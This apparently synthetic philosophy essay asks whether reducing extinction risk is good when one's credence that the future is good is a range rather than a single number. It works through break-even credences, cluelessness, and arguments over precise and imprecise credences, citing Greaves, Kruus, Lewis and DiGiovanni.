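# Reducing extinction risk when one's credence that the future is good is a range

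## What is being asked when the future might be good or bad?

Extinction risk reduction aims to make it less likely that humanity dies out. It includes tracking asteroids, preparing for engineered pandemics and trying to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. An obvious reason for much of this work is that a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill some eight billion people who are alive now. Longtermists, who hold that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, add that extinction would also prevent every life that would otherwise have come later, and they usually consider this a much stronger reason.

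The philosopher Derek Parfit made the point by comparing two hypothetical wars, an example Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward*. One war kills 99% of the world's population and the other kills everybody. Parfit thought the second was many times worse, although its death toll is only slightly higher, because it would also prevent all future lives.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use a main estimate of 10^24 for the expected number of future people. They also give a low estimate of 10^18, and a restricted one of 10^14 for readers who rule out both space settlement and conscious digital minds. Reducing the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, is worth as much as saving a million lives on the restricted estimate and 10^16 lives on the main one. They estimate that each $100 spent on the Spaceguard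 Survey, the NASA programme that looked for large asteroids near the Earth, lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16. On the main estimate, that amounts to at least 500 million additional lives. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

Nearly all of those 500 million are people who would get to exist, not people whom the survey would save from dying, so the calculation needs a premise about what their lives would be like. Greaves and MacAskill state that they add up welfare across everyone who ever lives, and that they assume people will on average have "lives of significantly positive welfare". They accept that if the continuation of civilisation were bad in expectation, reducing the risk of extinction would no longer be a good thing. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, make the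 same concession and allow that extinction might then be the lesser evil. In response, both papers point to other work that could improve the future as well as secure it, such as influencing the values of advanced AI systems.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, says explicitly that a larger future population is good if one expects the average life to have positive value. Not everyone who relies on this condition has examined it. A Sentience Institute essay reports its author's conversations about the matter with many longtermists in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Most of them had never explicitly considered the expected value of human expansion.

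Someone who does consider it may find that the evidence supports no definite answer, and no definite probability either.

### Credences, precise and imprecise

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Some credences are easy to work out. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani asks how confident one should be that the top card of a shuffled pack is a red picture card. Six of the fifty-two cards are, so the answer is 6/52, or 3/26. She then asks about snow in London on a New Year's Day some years off, where there is nothing like cards to count. A person might think snow not very likely, though far from impossible, and be unable to give an answer more precise than "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4". An imprecise credence is a range of values like this one, rather than a single number.

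The formal version uses a set of probability functions. A probability function assigns every proposition a number in a consistent way, so that the numbers for a proposition and its negation add up to 1. One function is enough to describe the beliefs of a person with precise credences, but a person with imprecise credences needs a set of them, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called her representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee, in which each function represents one member's opinions and the whole committee represents the person. Whatever is true on every function is true of her. If every function gives snow at New Year a higher number than snow at midsummer, then she is more confident of snow at New Year. If the functions give snow at New Year different numbers, she has no exact credence in it.

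The range is not an estimate of a true number hidden between its ends. If it were, one might sensibly take the middle as a best guess, and the imprecision would be gone. A representor also contains more information than the ranges one reads off it. Any function that assigns 0.4 to a good future, supposing humanity survives, assigns 0.6 to one that is not good, and no function in the set assigns a high probability to both. Calculations therefore have to be done separately for each function.

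An option's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Each probability function in a representor gives an option its own expected value, so the option has a set of expected values.

### A model of the choice

Suppose an act lowers the probability of extinction by *d*, and extinction has a value of zero. If humanity survives, its long-term future is either good, with value *G*, or bad, with value −*B*, where *G* and *B* are positive. The credence that the future is good, given survival, is *q*, so the expected value of survival is *qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*.

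Suppose the probability of extinction without the act is *r*. The long-term expected value of not acting is (1 − *r*) times the value of survival. The act raises the chance of survival to 1 − *r* + *d* and leaves the value of survival where it was. Subtract the one from the other and *r* drops out:

**long-term gain = *d*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*]**

Sorting futures into two kinds loses little for this purpose, because *G* can stand for the average value of all the futures that contain more value than disvalue, and *B* for the average badness of all those that contain less. It is less safe to assume that the act changes the chance of survival without changing what survival is like. Perhaps a civilisation that only just escapes destruction tends to turn out worse than one that was never in danger. In that case, *q* has to be the credence that the future is good in the cases where the act prevents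 extinction. The formula also leaves out the cost of the act and what extinction would do to people now living, so it gives the act's long-term gain rather than its total value.

Where does the gain change sign? It is zero when *qG* = (1 − *q*)*B*. Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q*(*G* + *B*) = *B*, and so

**break-even credence = *B*/(*G* + *B*)**

Survival is good in expectation when one's credence in a good future is above *B*/(*G* + *B*), and bad in expectation when it is below. This threshold is one half only when *G* and *B* are equal. If *B* is three times *G*, the credence must be above 0.75 for survival to be worth having, whereas if *G* is three times *B*, anything above 0.25 is enough.

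Now let *q* be imprecise, taking every value from 0.4 to 0.7 across the representor. These endpoints are illustrative. In the standard case, the good and bad futures are equally large (*G* = *B* = *V*), so the gain simplifies to *d*(2*q* − 1)*V*. This is −0.2*dV* at *q* = 0.4, zero at 0.5, and +0.4*dV* at 0.7. Some probability functions in the representor rank the act above doing nothing and others rank it below, so the comparison is indeterminate. The table compares the standard case with two others that have the same range for *q*.

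| Size of good and bad futures | Break-even credence | Gain at *q* = 0.4 | Gain at *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* = *V*, *B* = *V* (standard case) | 0.5 | −0.2*dV* | +0.4*dV* |
| *G* = 3*V*, *B* = *V* | 0.25 | +0.6*dV* | +1.8*dV* |
| *G* = *V*, *B* = 3*V* | 0.75 | −1.4*dV* | −0.2*dV* |

So imprecision about *q* is not enough by itself to leave the sign of the gain unsettled. In the second row of the table, survival is better on every probability function, and in the third it is worse on every one. With *q* running from 0.4 to 0.7, the sign is unsettled only if *B* lies between two thirds of *G* and seven thirds of *G*. But a person may well be unsure about the ratio of *B* to *G* too. Greaves and MacAskill describe a representor more broadly, as a set of pairs of a probability function and a value function. Such a representor could contain all three rows of the table at once.

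If *d* is 10^-8 and *V* is the value of 10^14 good lives, as on the restricted estimate, then *dV* is worth a million lives, and the standard case yields anything from a loss worth 200,000 lives to a gain worth 400,000. On the main estimate both figures are ten billion times larger, so the possible loss is still half the possible gain. Much of the longtermist case rests on the size of the future, but size multiplies whatever is inside the bracket. If that could be negative or positive, a bigger future means a bigger possible loss as well as a bigger possible gain.

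### The value of the future, the effect of the act, and what one ought to do

The formula helps to separate objections to extinction risk reduction that are often confused. Some concern whether the future is good, which depends on *q*, *G* and *B*, while others concern whether the act lowers the risk, which depends on *d*. Someone who is quite sure that survival would be good can still doubt that a particular donation makes it more likely. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) expresses this second kind of doubt about projects aimed at the far future. He argues that there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims, and he doesn't expect any to emerge. Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, points out that the change an act makes to the probability of an outcome can be negative.

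If an act meant to prevent extinction instead makes it more likely, *d* is negative. The act then does long-term harm if survival is good in expectation, and long-term good if survival is bad in expectation. The standard case keeps *d* positive and known, which isolates the uncertainty about the future itself. This assumption also favors the act, since in practice *d* would often have a range of its own.

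Doubts about the size of the gain are a separate issue. Thorstad uses a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction. In that model, cutting this century's risk by some fraction *f* adds only *fv*, however long humanity might last. Eliminating this century's risk would add the value of just one century, because the next century would still carry the same risk. At a risk of 20% per century, the whole expected future is worth just four times the present century. If that is right, longtermists have overestimated *V*, perhaps enormously, and other good causes may compete with reducing extinction risk. But it gives no reason to think survival is bad, and Thorstad grants his opponents their ethical assumptions, including the value of future lives.

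Even when credences are precise, facts about value do not immediately settle what one ought to do. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond for her football. Her joy might outweigh the damage to his clothes, so that wading in would have the best effects, but one could still hold that he is free to stay dry. If the child were drowning, he would have to go in. Greaves and colleagues think that reducing extinction risk resembles the drowning case, because so much is at stake and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

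The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. When credences are imprecise, there is typically no single such option, because different probability functions in the range rank different options highest. One candidate replacement permits any act that no alternative beats on every function. Another compares acts only by their lowest expected values. The two rules can give different verdicts in the same case, so knowing that the comparison is indeterminate does not settle whether acting is permissible.

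### How the debate arose

Doubts about reasoning from remote consequences go back at least to 1903, when G. E. Moore wrote, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that no one would guide a choice by forecasts running beyond a few centuries. The current debate starts with James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). According to Burch-Brown's summary in *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), Lenman argued that consequentialism can provide no basis for ethical guidance because people are irredeemably ignorant of most of the consequences of their actions. Burch-Brown thought this too pessimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others.

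In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves agreed with Lenman that nobody can have much more than 50% confidence about which of two acts will actually turn out better over all of time. But she held that for small everyday acts, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to an extra dictator in the next century, but not helping her might do so just as plausibly. The effects don't cancel when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves called this complex cluelessness, and explored imprecise credences as a way to describe it. Her leading example was distributing bednets, which saves children but also affects the size of the population, when it is unclear whether a larger population is a good thing.

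Mogensen combined imprecise credences with a permissive rule of choice to argue that a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. His paper circulated from 2019 and appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021.

That same year Greaves and MacAskill concluded that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine strong longtermism. Their test case is a probability function on which $100 of work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. They reach this figure by assuming fewer future people, a smaller risk of catastrophe and less effective spending, and they judge that no reasonable representor contains such a function. Each of these changes shrinks the expected benefit but leaves it positive, whereas moving *q* below the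 break-even credence makes it negative.

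## Why hold a range of credences instead of exactly one half?

A person who cannot tell whether the future will be good might assign a credence of exactly one half. This seems as modest as holding a range around one half and is much easier to calculate with, but it has very different consequences. In the standard case, a credence of exactly one half makes the good and bad futures cancel out, however large they are, so the case for preventing extinction rests on the people alive today. A range around one half does not produce this cancellation. It therefore matters whether not knowing is a reason to treat good and bad futures as equally likely.

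### Simple and complex cluelessness

Sometimes a credence of exactly one half is reasonable. Greaves considers someone deciding whether to move her hand to the left. The movement disturbs the air, which could eventually lead to a hurricane in Bangladesh, then to homelessness, a political uprising and democratic reform. Keeping her hand still could do the same. Her choice will very probably make some large difference to history, and there is no reason to expect its effects to cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The walker tends to end up further from the start the more steps she takes, and after a million steps she is, on average, about 800 steps away.

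The effects of moving a hand or helping an old lady across the road cancel out in expectation, because for every story about what acting might cause, there is an equally plausible one about not acting. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Greaves's argument depends on a principle of indifference, which says that if someone's evidence favours none of several incompatible possibilities over the others, she should give them all the same credence. Applied without restriction, this principle leads to contradictions. Suppose all one knows about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a credence of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but only one tenth if they are ten possible colours. Many philosophers have abandoned the principle because of such problems. Greaves thinks they go too far, since nearly everyone relies on something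 like it when tossing a coin they know nothing about, as do statisticians when interpreting medical trials. She admits that nobody knows how to state the correct, restricted version, but she considers it obvious that the hand case qualifies, because the competing stories match in every detail.

Complex cluelessness arises when the reasons on the two sides don't match. Greaves gives three conditions for it, which concern a choice between two acts:

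- CC1: There is some reason to expect the first act to have substantially better unforeseeable consequences, as a systematic tendency and not by a fluke.
- CC2: There is also some reason to expect the same of the second act.
- CC3: It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Arguments that the world has too many people, for instance, rest on different facts from arguments that it has too few, so the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical. Greaves holds that no remotely plausible principle requires a person to split her credence equally between a claim and its negation whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

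Greaves uses these conditions to discuss bednets. She doesn't apply them to whether the future will be good, but they seem to fit that question too. The first act would be one that lowers the risk of extinction, and the second would be doing nothing. Rising life expectancy and falling child mortality give some reason to expect humanity to do well if it survives. Factory farming and the prospect of digital minds that suffer give some reason to expect a future with more bad than good. It is hard to say how much a century of falling child mortality should count against a conjecture about digital minds, and the two considerations aren't symmetrical.

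Greaves's conditions don't fit this case perfectly. They concern consequences that nobody can foresee, whereas survival is the act's aim. Nobody can foresee what survival will be like, though. Also, someone who thinks the evidence clearly points one way will reject CC3, and so has no reason to hold a range that includes the break-even credence.

### One half compared with a range around it

The previous calculations left out the people now living. To bring them in, suppose *V* is the value of 10^16 good lives, and count each of the 8 × 10^9 people alive today as one good life that extinction would take away. An act that lowers the probability of extinction by *d* then has, in lives,

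**total gain = *d*[(2*q* − 1) × 10^16 + 8 × 10^9]**

If *q* is exactly one half, the first term is zero. With *d* at 10^-8, the act is then worth the lives of 80 present people. That is a good reason to act, and one can compare it with other uses of the same money.

If *q* runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the first term runs from a loss of 20 million lives to a gain of 40 million. The 80 lives are still there, but they make almost no difference to either figure. To find the new break-even credence, set the bracket to zero:

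**2*q* − 1 = −(8 × 10^9)/10^16 = −8 × 10^-7, so *q* = 0.5 − 4 × 10^-7**

Counting everyone alive moves the break-even credence from 0.5 to 0.4999996. Present lives can settle the matter only for someone whose representor contains no value of *q* below 0.4999996. Even a range that extends one millionth to either side of one half is too wide, because at its lower end the act does harm equivalent to 120 lives.

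At least when the future is large, a credence of exactly one half leads to a different conclusion from a range around one half. Someone whose credence is exactly one half should think reducing extinction risk is good, but for someone with a range, the comparison between acting and not acting is indeterminate. Greaves considers several decision rules for such cases.

### Insensitivity to sweetening

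If two piles of money are equal, adding a penny to one makes it more valuable than the other. Philosophers call such an addition a sweetening. Any sweetening breaks a genuine tie, but a small one doesn't settle an indeterminate comparison. It is uncomfortable to call eight billion lives a small sweetening, but they are one next to 10^16 lives. At *q* = 0.4, the long-term term is −2 × 10^15 lives before multiplying by *d*, so the benefit to present people would have to be more than 250,000 times as large to outweigh it.

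Evidence can be a sweetening too. *Chilling out on epistemic rationality* (Schoenfield 2012) describes a confused detective who is sure that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 say it was Smith, and the gun was his. But Smith has an alibi, the footprints belong to Jones, and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective is no more confident that Smith did it than that Jones did. Then she learns that 69 witnesses, not 68, named Smith. Schoenfield thinks the detective may reasonably remain undecided. She would have been just as confused if she had known about all 69 from the start, and the order in which she hears the evidence should make no difference.

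A single number for each suspect cannot describe this state of mind. If neither number is greater, they are equal, and then the slightest extra evidence against Smith must make him the likelier culprit. Similarly, if one believes a coin is fair, any sign of a bias towards heads makes heads more likely than tails. A set of probability functions can describe the detective's state of mind. Smith is more likely to be guilty on some of these functions, and Jones on others. The extra witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt on all of them, but on some it is still not above a half.

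The same thing happens with credences about whether the future will be good. Suppose someone learns a fact that is 1.1 times as likely if the future will be good as if it will be bad, and all her probability functions agree on this ratio. By Bayes' theorem, her range of 0.4 to 0.7 becomes roughly 0.42 to 0.72. She is now more confident of a good future, but the comparison is as indeterminate as before. If she had started at exactly one half, the same fact would have moved her to about 0.524, and the long-term gain would have gone from zero to about 60,000 times the value of all present lives.

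This insensitivity has limits. If the fact were more than 1.5 times as likely given a good future as given a bad one, even the lowest value in her range would rise above one half, and survival would then be good in expectation on every credence function.

### Kruus's calculations from a precise credence

Kruus (2025), in the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, uses a precise credence. The title refers to ignorance about value, which in its strong form means having no idea how good or bad the world will be thousands or millions of years from now. In support, Kruus cites the poor record of long-range forecasts. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for twenty years and found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Some demographers think population forecasts should stop at around thirty years. Estimates of the value of the future, however, assume that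 people's lives will be good on average over the next 100 million to 10 billion years.

Kruus infers that nobody has any reason to think good futures are more likely than bad ones. A rational person's probabilities should therefore be symmetric around a value of zero, since "every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia". The expected value of the long-term future is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the number of present lives it is expected to save.

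Kruus appeals to Greaves for the idea that matching possibilities deserve equal credence. But she applied that idea to the hurricane and denied that it works when the arguments on each side differ in kind. Kruus's own discussion suggests that they do differ here. He considers the objection that human lives, perhaps for biological reasons, are rarely so bad that a person would be better off never having been born. He replies that most wild animals may suffer more than they enjoy, that digital minds may be numerous, and that natural selection can favour unpleasant experiences. These are serious points, but they don't mirror the objection, so anyone who has thought about them has evidence on both sides and no obvious reason to think that it balances exactly. A poor forecasting record shows that people know little about the distant future, but the little they know could still favour one side.

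The problem with the coloured book also applies here. If we sort futures into good and bad, indifference gives each a credence of one half. If we instead sort them by whether humans do well and whether other sentient beings do well, there are four groups, and it isn't obvious how many of them are good overall.

Kruus illustrates his view with two bets. One pays a billion dollars if a fair coin lands heads and costs a billion if it lands tails, so its expected value is zero. The other has a 90% chance of winning ten dollars and a 10% chance of losing ten, so its expected value is eight dollars, which makes it the better bet. But this ranking depends on the coin being fair. If the probability of heads is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.7, the first bet's expected value could be anywhere from −$200 million to +$400 million, so neither bet is clearly better.

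Kruus next works out how a credence of one half would change a well-known cost-effectiveness estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards. They assume this would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. Their cost per life-year saved is *C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*), where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of extinction events in a century without the programme, *L* the life-years lost in such an event, and *R* the 1% reduction. They put *L* at 10^16 and estimate *N* in three ways: from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, from the dangers of research on pandemic pathogens, and by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

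If the long-term future has an expected value of zero, only present people count. Kruus therefore replaces *L* with 4 × 10^11, which is 50 years for each of eight billion people. He compares the results with $100 per life-year, his figure for the best global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Kruus's table of results appears to leave out *R*. With *N* at 0.02, the formula gives $250 billion divided by (0.02 × 4 × 10^11 × 0.01), which is $3,125. The table gives about $32, roughly the result without the 0.01. Every row is missing the same factor of a hundred.

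| How *N* is estimated | *N*, as Kruus gives it | Cost per life-year in Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Cost at *q* = 0.5, as Kruus prints it | Cost at *q* = 0.5, with the 1% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $32 to $126 | $3,125 to $12,500 |
| Pathogen research | 1.6 × 10^-6 to 8 × 10^-5 | $31 to $1,600 | $7,891 to $394,571 | $780,000 to $39 million |
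| Wars and terrorism | 5 × 10^-5 to 1.4 × 10^-4 | $18 to $50 | $4,509 to $12,626 | $450,000 to $1.25 million |

The first row contains a smaller error. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower figure for *N* is 0.0005, not 0.005, which raises the top of the corrected range from $12,500 to $125,000.

Other figures in Millett and Snyder-Beattie support the correction. They repeat their calculation with discount rates that make distant generations count for almost nothing. At a rate of 1% a year, the survey estimate is $770 to $30,000 per life-year. The corrected figures, with the right value of *N*, are about four times as large, and the same ratio holds for the other two methods.

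The correction strengthens Kruus's first conclusion. He reports that at a credence of one half, the health programme is less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities on all but one of six estimates (the two ends of each range). With the correction, it is less cost-effective on all six, and even on the cheapest estimate it costs about 31 times as much. A person with a credence of exactly one half still has a reason to want extinction prevented, but this programme would be an expensive way to try to prevent it.

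For his second conclusion, Kruus calculates how probable a good future has to be for the programme to cost less than $100 per life-year on at least four of the six estimates. He finds that 50.1% is enough, but this calculation also leaves out the 1%. With the 1% restored, the required probability is about 66% if futures are either wholly good or wholly bad, and about 81% if they are spread evenly between the two extremes, as Kruus assumes. So the programme is much less robust to doubts about the future than he suggests. Suppose again that futures are wholly good or wholly bad and that *q* runs from 0.4 to 0.7. The programme just passes the test at the top of the range, but if *q* is appreciably below one half, it does more harm than good in the long run.

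The missing factor doesn't affect a separate table in Kruus, which doesn't involve the programme. This table shows how probable a good future must be for the future's expected value to reach 10^14 lives, the threshold he sets for calling it astronomical. If there will be 10^24 people, a probability of 50.00000001% is enough. He puts the required probability at 50.01% for 10^18 people and 100% for 10^14. Kruus concludes from this that longtermism is fairly safe from doubts about whether the future will be good or bad, if the future is big enough and people aren't completely ignorant about it.

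With 10^24 people to come, a credence of 50.00000001% that the future is good makes survival astronomically good in expectation, while a credence of 49.99999999% makes it astronomically bad. Someone who insists on a precise credence close to one half must therefore get its tenth decimal place right, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle that digit. This seems a better argument for holding a range than for trusting the future to be good.

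Kruus's smallest population figure, taken from work by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears on depopulation, is only 30 billion future people. With *V* that small, the worst long-term result in the range of 0.4 to 0.7 is a loss equivalent to 6 billion lives, again before multiplying by *d*. The 8 billion present lives outweigh this loss, so preventing extinction comes out better on every probability function. The same is true whenever *V* is below 40 billion. Above that, preventing extinction comes out worse on the probability functions at the lower end of the range.

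### The case for a single number

Rejecting exactly one half doesn't commit anyone to a range, since one could hold a precise credence such as 0.55. Greaves describes a "sceptical response" to complex cluelessness, which is roughly that rational people have a definite credence in everything they consider. On this view, each person in a hard case has to settle on her own number by whatever means she can, and the expected values then follow. Two people with the same evidence may reach different answers, but neither is clueless about what to do. Greaves allows that this response may be correct.

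She also argues that decisions about careers, having children or even giving up caffeine have the same structure as her bednets case, with good arguments on both sides and no standard way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without much distress, so perhaps those who feel paralysed about charity are making too much of an ordinary difficulty.

Mogensen is less sympathetic and calls the precise answer naive. Gregory Lewis quotes that remark in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* but says he holds the view anyway. He agrees that something is wrong with a quick guess about the distant future, but he thinks the problem is that the guess is fragile, not that it is precise. A credence is resilient if further thought is unlikely to change it, like a credence of one half in a fair coin landing heads, and fragile if further thought is likely to change it. Lewis thinks economic growth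 in poorer countries is probably good for the long-term future, but he would expect his estimate to change if he spent an hour, a week or a decade on the question. On his account, simple cluelessness is resilient uncertainty, which isn't worth investigating, and complex cluelessness is fragile uncertainty, which may well be.

A credence's fragility is information that a single number leaves out, but it doesn't affect expected value. If *q* is 0.55 and *V* is 10^16 lives, the long-term gain is 10^15 lives multiplied by *d*, whether or not another week's thought would change the 0.55. Lewis accepts this. If he had to decide at gunpoint where to donate, he would follow his best guess rather than toss a coin.

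Lewis also argues that ranges work badly. One of his objections is that if an act is better than its alternative under a thousand probability functions and worse under one, the comparison is indeterminate, even if that one is the least plausible. He thinks people nearly always have some sense of which functions are more plausible, and should use it.

Another complaint is that ranges can be immune to evidence. If a representor for a coin of unknown bias contains every possible probability of heads between 0 and 1, the range still runs from 0 to 1 even after a million tosses, because for any final value there is some starting function that would have led to it. A range of 0.4 to 0.7 for the credence that the future is good doesn't have this problem, since moderately strong evidence would move it entirely above one half. But Lewis raises a milder version of the complaint, that it would be easy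 to include a few functions that change little in response to any evidence one is likely to get, and then the comparison might never become determinate.

The objection most directly relevant to the standard case is that it is hard to justify setting an endpoint at 0.4 rather than 0.35 or 0.51. Nobody can identify the exact limits of her representor by introspection, yet the verdict can depend on them. Lewis grants that precise credences have a similar problem, but he thinks it is less serious because people who use them can weigh and average the candidate credences.

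Lewis also offers some evidence from forecasting. In December 2017 a forecasting website asked whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and gave a probability of 10%. None of them scheduled one. His average error over many such questions, on a measure called the Brier score, was about 0.23. The median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32, and always answering 50% would score 0.5. So people who put exact numbers on uncertain questions tend to do better than chance, and Lewis thinks questions about long-run consequences differ from these only in degree.

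Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, takes cluelessness seriously but models it without ranges. In a passage that Lewis quotes, he predicts that a person's guesses will do no better than random for some length of time, which might be a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Lewis thinks the forecasting record favours the fraction of a second. But Tetlock's experts were getting close to chance after five years, so their record gives little reason for confidence about the next million years.

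### Dilation

A stranger objection is that learning something can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Schoenfield gives an example with the same detective. Smith and Jones are in separate cells, and a fair coin toss determined who went into which. A new witness looks into the cells and says that the person in Cell 1 is guilty. The detective won't find out until tomorrow who is in Cell 1.

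Suppose her credence in Smith's guilt ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the new witness is right 60% of the time. Before the witness speaks, each of her probability functions assigns 0.5 to the guilt of whoever is in Cell 1, because the coin was fair. Afterwards, each assigns 0.6, so she has a precise credence that favours Cell 1. The next day she learns that Smith is in Cell 1, and her credence spreads out to a range from about 0.39 to 0.78. The range would have been the same if she had learned that it was Jones, so she knows in advance that her credence will spread out whichever name she hears.

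That looks irrational, because it seems that someone who knows what she will reasonably believe tomorrow, when she has more information, should believe it today. Schoenfield takes this objection seriously, and responds by distinguishing what the evidence supports from what people ought to believe, given their limited abilities. She holds that the evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people often shouldn't have one because they can't work out what it is. If she is right, a perfect reasoner with today's evidence would have an exact value for *q*, and people need a range only because they can't reason that well. Another possible reply is that the coin only let the detective avoid the hard question of who did it, and that the detective has to face it again on learning the name.

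Dilation makes ranges look odd, but it doesn't help anyone find the right single credence that the future will be good. Neither does Adam Elga's objection, which concerns how people with imprecise credences respond to a series of bets.

### Is a best guess any less arbitrary?

The fullest reply to Lewis is Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* He concedes that the endpoints of a range are arbitrary, because people's credences are vague and a set of exact probability functions models them only roughly. But he argues that a single number is even more arbitrary, and that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make all of them that way.

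The standard case supports his claim. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.7, moving the lower end to 0.35 or 0.45 changes nothing, because the range still includes values on both sides of the break-even credence. Moving it to 0.51 makes survival good on every credence function in the range, which turns an indeterminate comparison into a favourable one, but that is a large adjustment. A much smaller adjustment to a precise credence, from 0.51 to 0.49, turns a strong reason for the act into an equally strong reason against it.

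In the comments below the essay *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, its author argues that accepting vague endpoints isn't enough. If no sharp line separates plausible from implausible probability functions, then plausibility presumably comes in degrees, and a good decision rule should take account of them. One commenter replies that the functions in a representor are simply those that nobody has reason to rank against each other, so there are no degrees to use. Lewis anticipates that degrees would lead back to a single number, because once the functions have weights, one can take their average.

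But the weights need a basis. DiGiovanni considers giving every function the same weight, and finds that this brings back the problems of the principle of indifference. An appendix to his essay, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, describes Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides up to one unit long. The probability that a cube's side is under half a unit is 1/2 if one spreads one's credence evenly over the length of the side, but 1/4 if one spreads it evenly over the area of a face.

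The same problem arises for whether the future is good or bad. If *q* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, spreading the weight evenly over these probabilities gives an average of exactly 0.5. Spreading it evenly over the odds in favour of a good future, which run from 2:3 to 3:2, gives an average probability of about 0.513, and spreading it evenly over the odds against gives about 0.487. None of these methods seems more natural than the others, yet with 10^16 lives at stake, the first implies a modest benefit to present people, the second an enormous gain and the third an enormous loss.

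Intuition might supply the weights instead. Most people can give a number if forced to, and it may be better than the other numbers they could have given. DiGiovanni accepts this but denies that it makes the number better than declining to give one. Intuitions about unfamiliar matters can be systematically wrong. He mentions Tetlock's finding that undergraduates forecast worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's optimism about untrained people. Someone who must choose an act also needn't pretend to have an exact credence, since she may have other reasons for choosing that act.

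DiGiovanni points out that a range isn't a random guess, so precise forecasters' record of beating chance doesn't count against using one. He grants a more charitable version of the argument, that forecasters who used very wide ranges would waste information. But he disputes how far this carries over, since nobody has checked a forecast about the far future. Even in geopolitics, he knows of no evidence that forecasts keep improving as decimal places are added. If two decimal places are useful there, that doesn't help someone whose verdict depends on the tenth.

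None of this proves that a precise credence is irrational. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield judge credences by the accuracy of the guesses those credences support. By that standard, without new evidence, it is always irrational to replace a precise credence with a range, but it can be rational to replace a range with a precise credence. So a person who starts with a range of 0.4 to 0.7 may be free to settle on 0.55. DiGiovanni's *Permissive epistemology doesn't imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness* points out, however, that being allowed to be precise doesn't make precision the default.

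She would be equally free to settle on 0.45, which turns a long-term gain of 10^15 × *d* lives into a loss of the same size. A credence of exactly one half would avoid both results, but it would be justified only if her reasons for expecting a good future exactly matched her reasons for expecting a bad one.

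## Do the arguments about the future's value support both signs?

Some reasons for expecting a good or bad future are extrapolations from history, which get weaker the further ahead they reach. Others are general arguments about how powerful beings tend to behave. These might hold at any date, but nobody has been able to test them over long periods.

### Reasons to expect a good future

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) try to judge whether, all things considered, reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. They mostly assume that welfare is what matters and that it can be summed across beings. They also assume that nearly all welfare, good or bad, lies in futures where humans or their descendants settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings.

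In their main argument, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents will want with what a person today would want after long and careful reflection. Future agents will probably have very powerful tools, so the world will largely reflect their preferences. Those preferences are parallel to the reflective person's if future agents want the same things, anti-parallel if they value exactly what she disvalues, and orthogonal if they care about things she considers neutral. Agents could want so many different things that values drifting at random would be far more likely to end up orthogonal than anti-parallel. If future agents also reflect carefully, with more knowledge and more time, their values should end up closer to parallel. So on average, future preferences should fall somewhere between parallel and orthogonal.

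This matters most if future agents can create minds designed to feel as much happiness or suffering as possible. Kind agents might fill computers with blissful minds, and cruel agents might fill them with minds in agony. Such minds would produce far more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than anything that happens by accident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect more bliss than agony because they expect much more kindness than cruelty.

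The argument doesn't depend on any trend continuing, which is its great advantage over an appeal to history. But it mainly concerns what agents intend, and some very large bad outcomes have happened even though such outcomes may rarely be anyone's aim. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that agents with orthogonal values could do terrible harm as a side effect. They give the example of factory farming, which people developed to get meat, not to make animals suffer.

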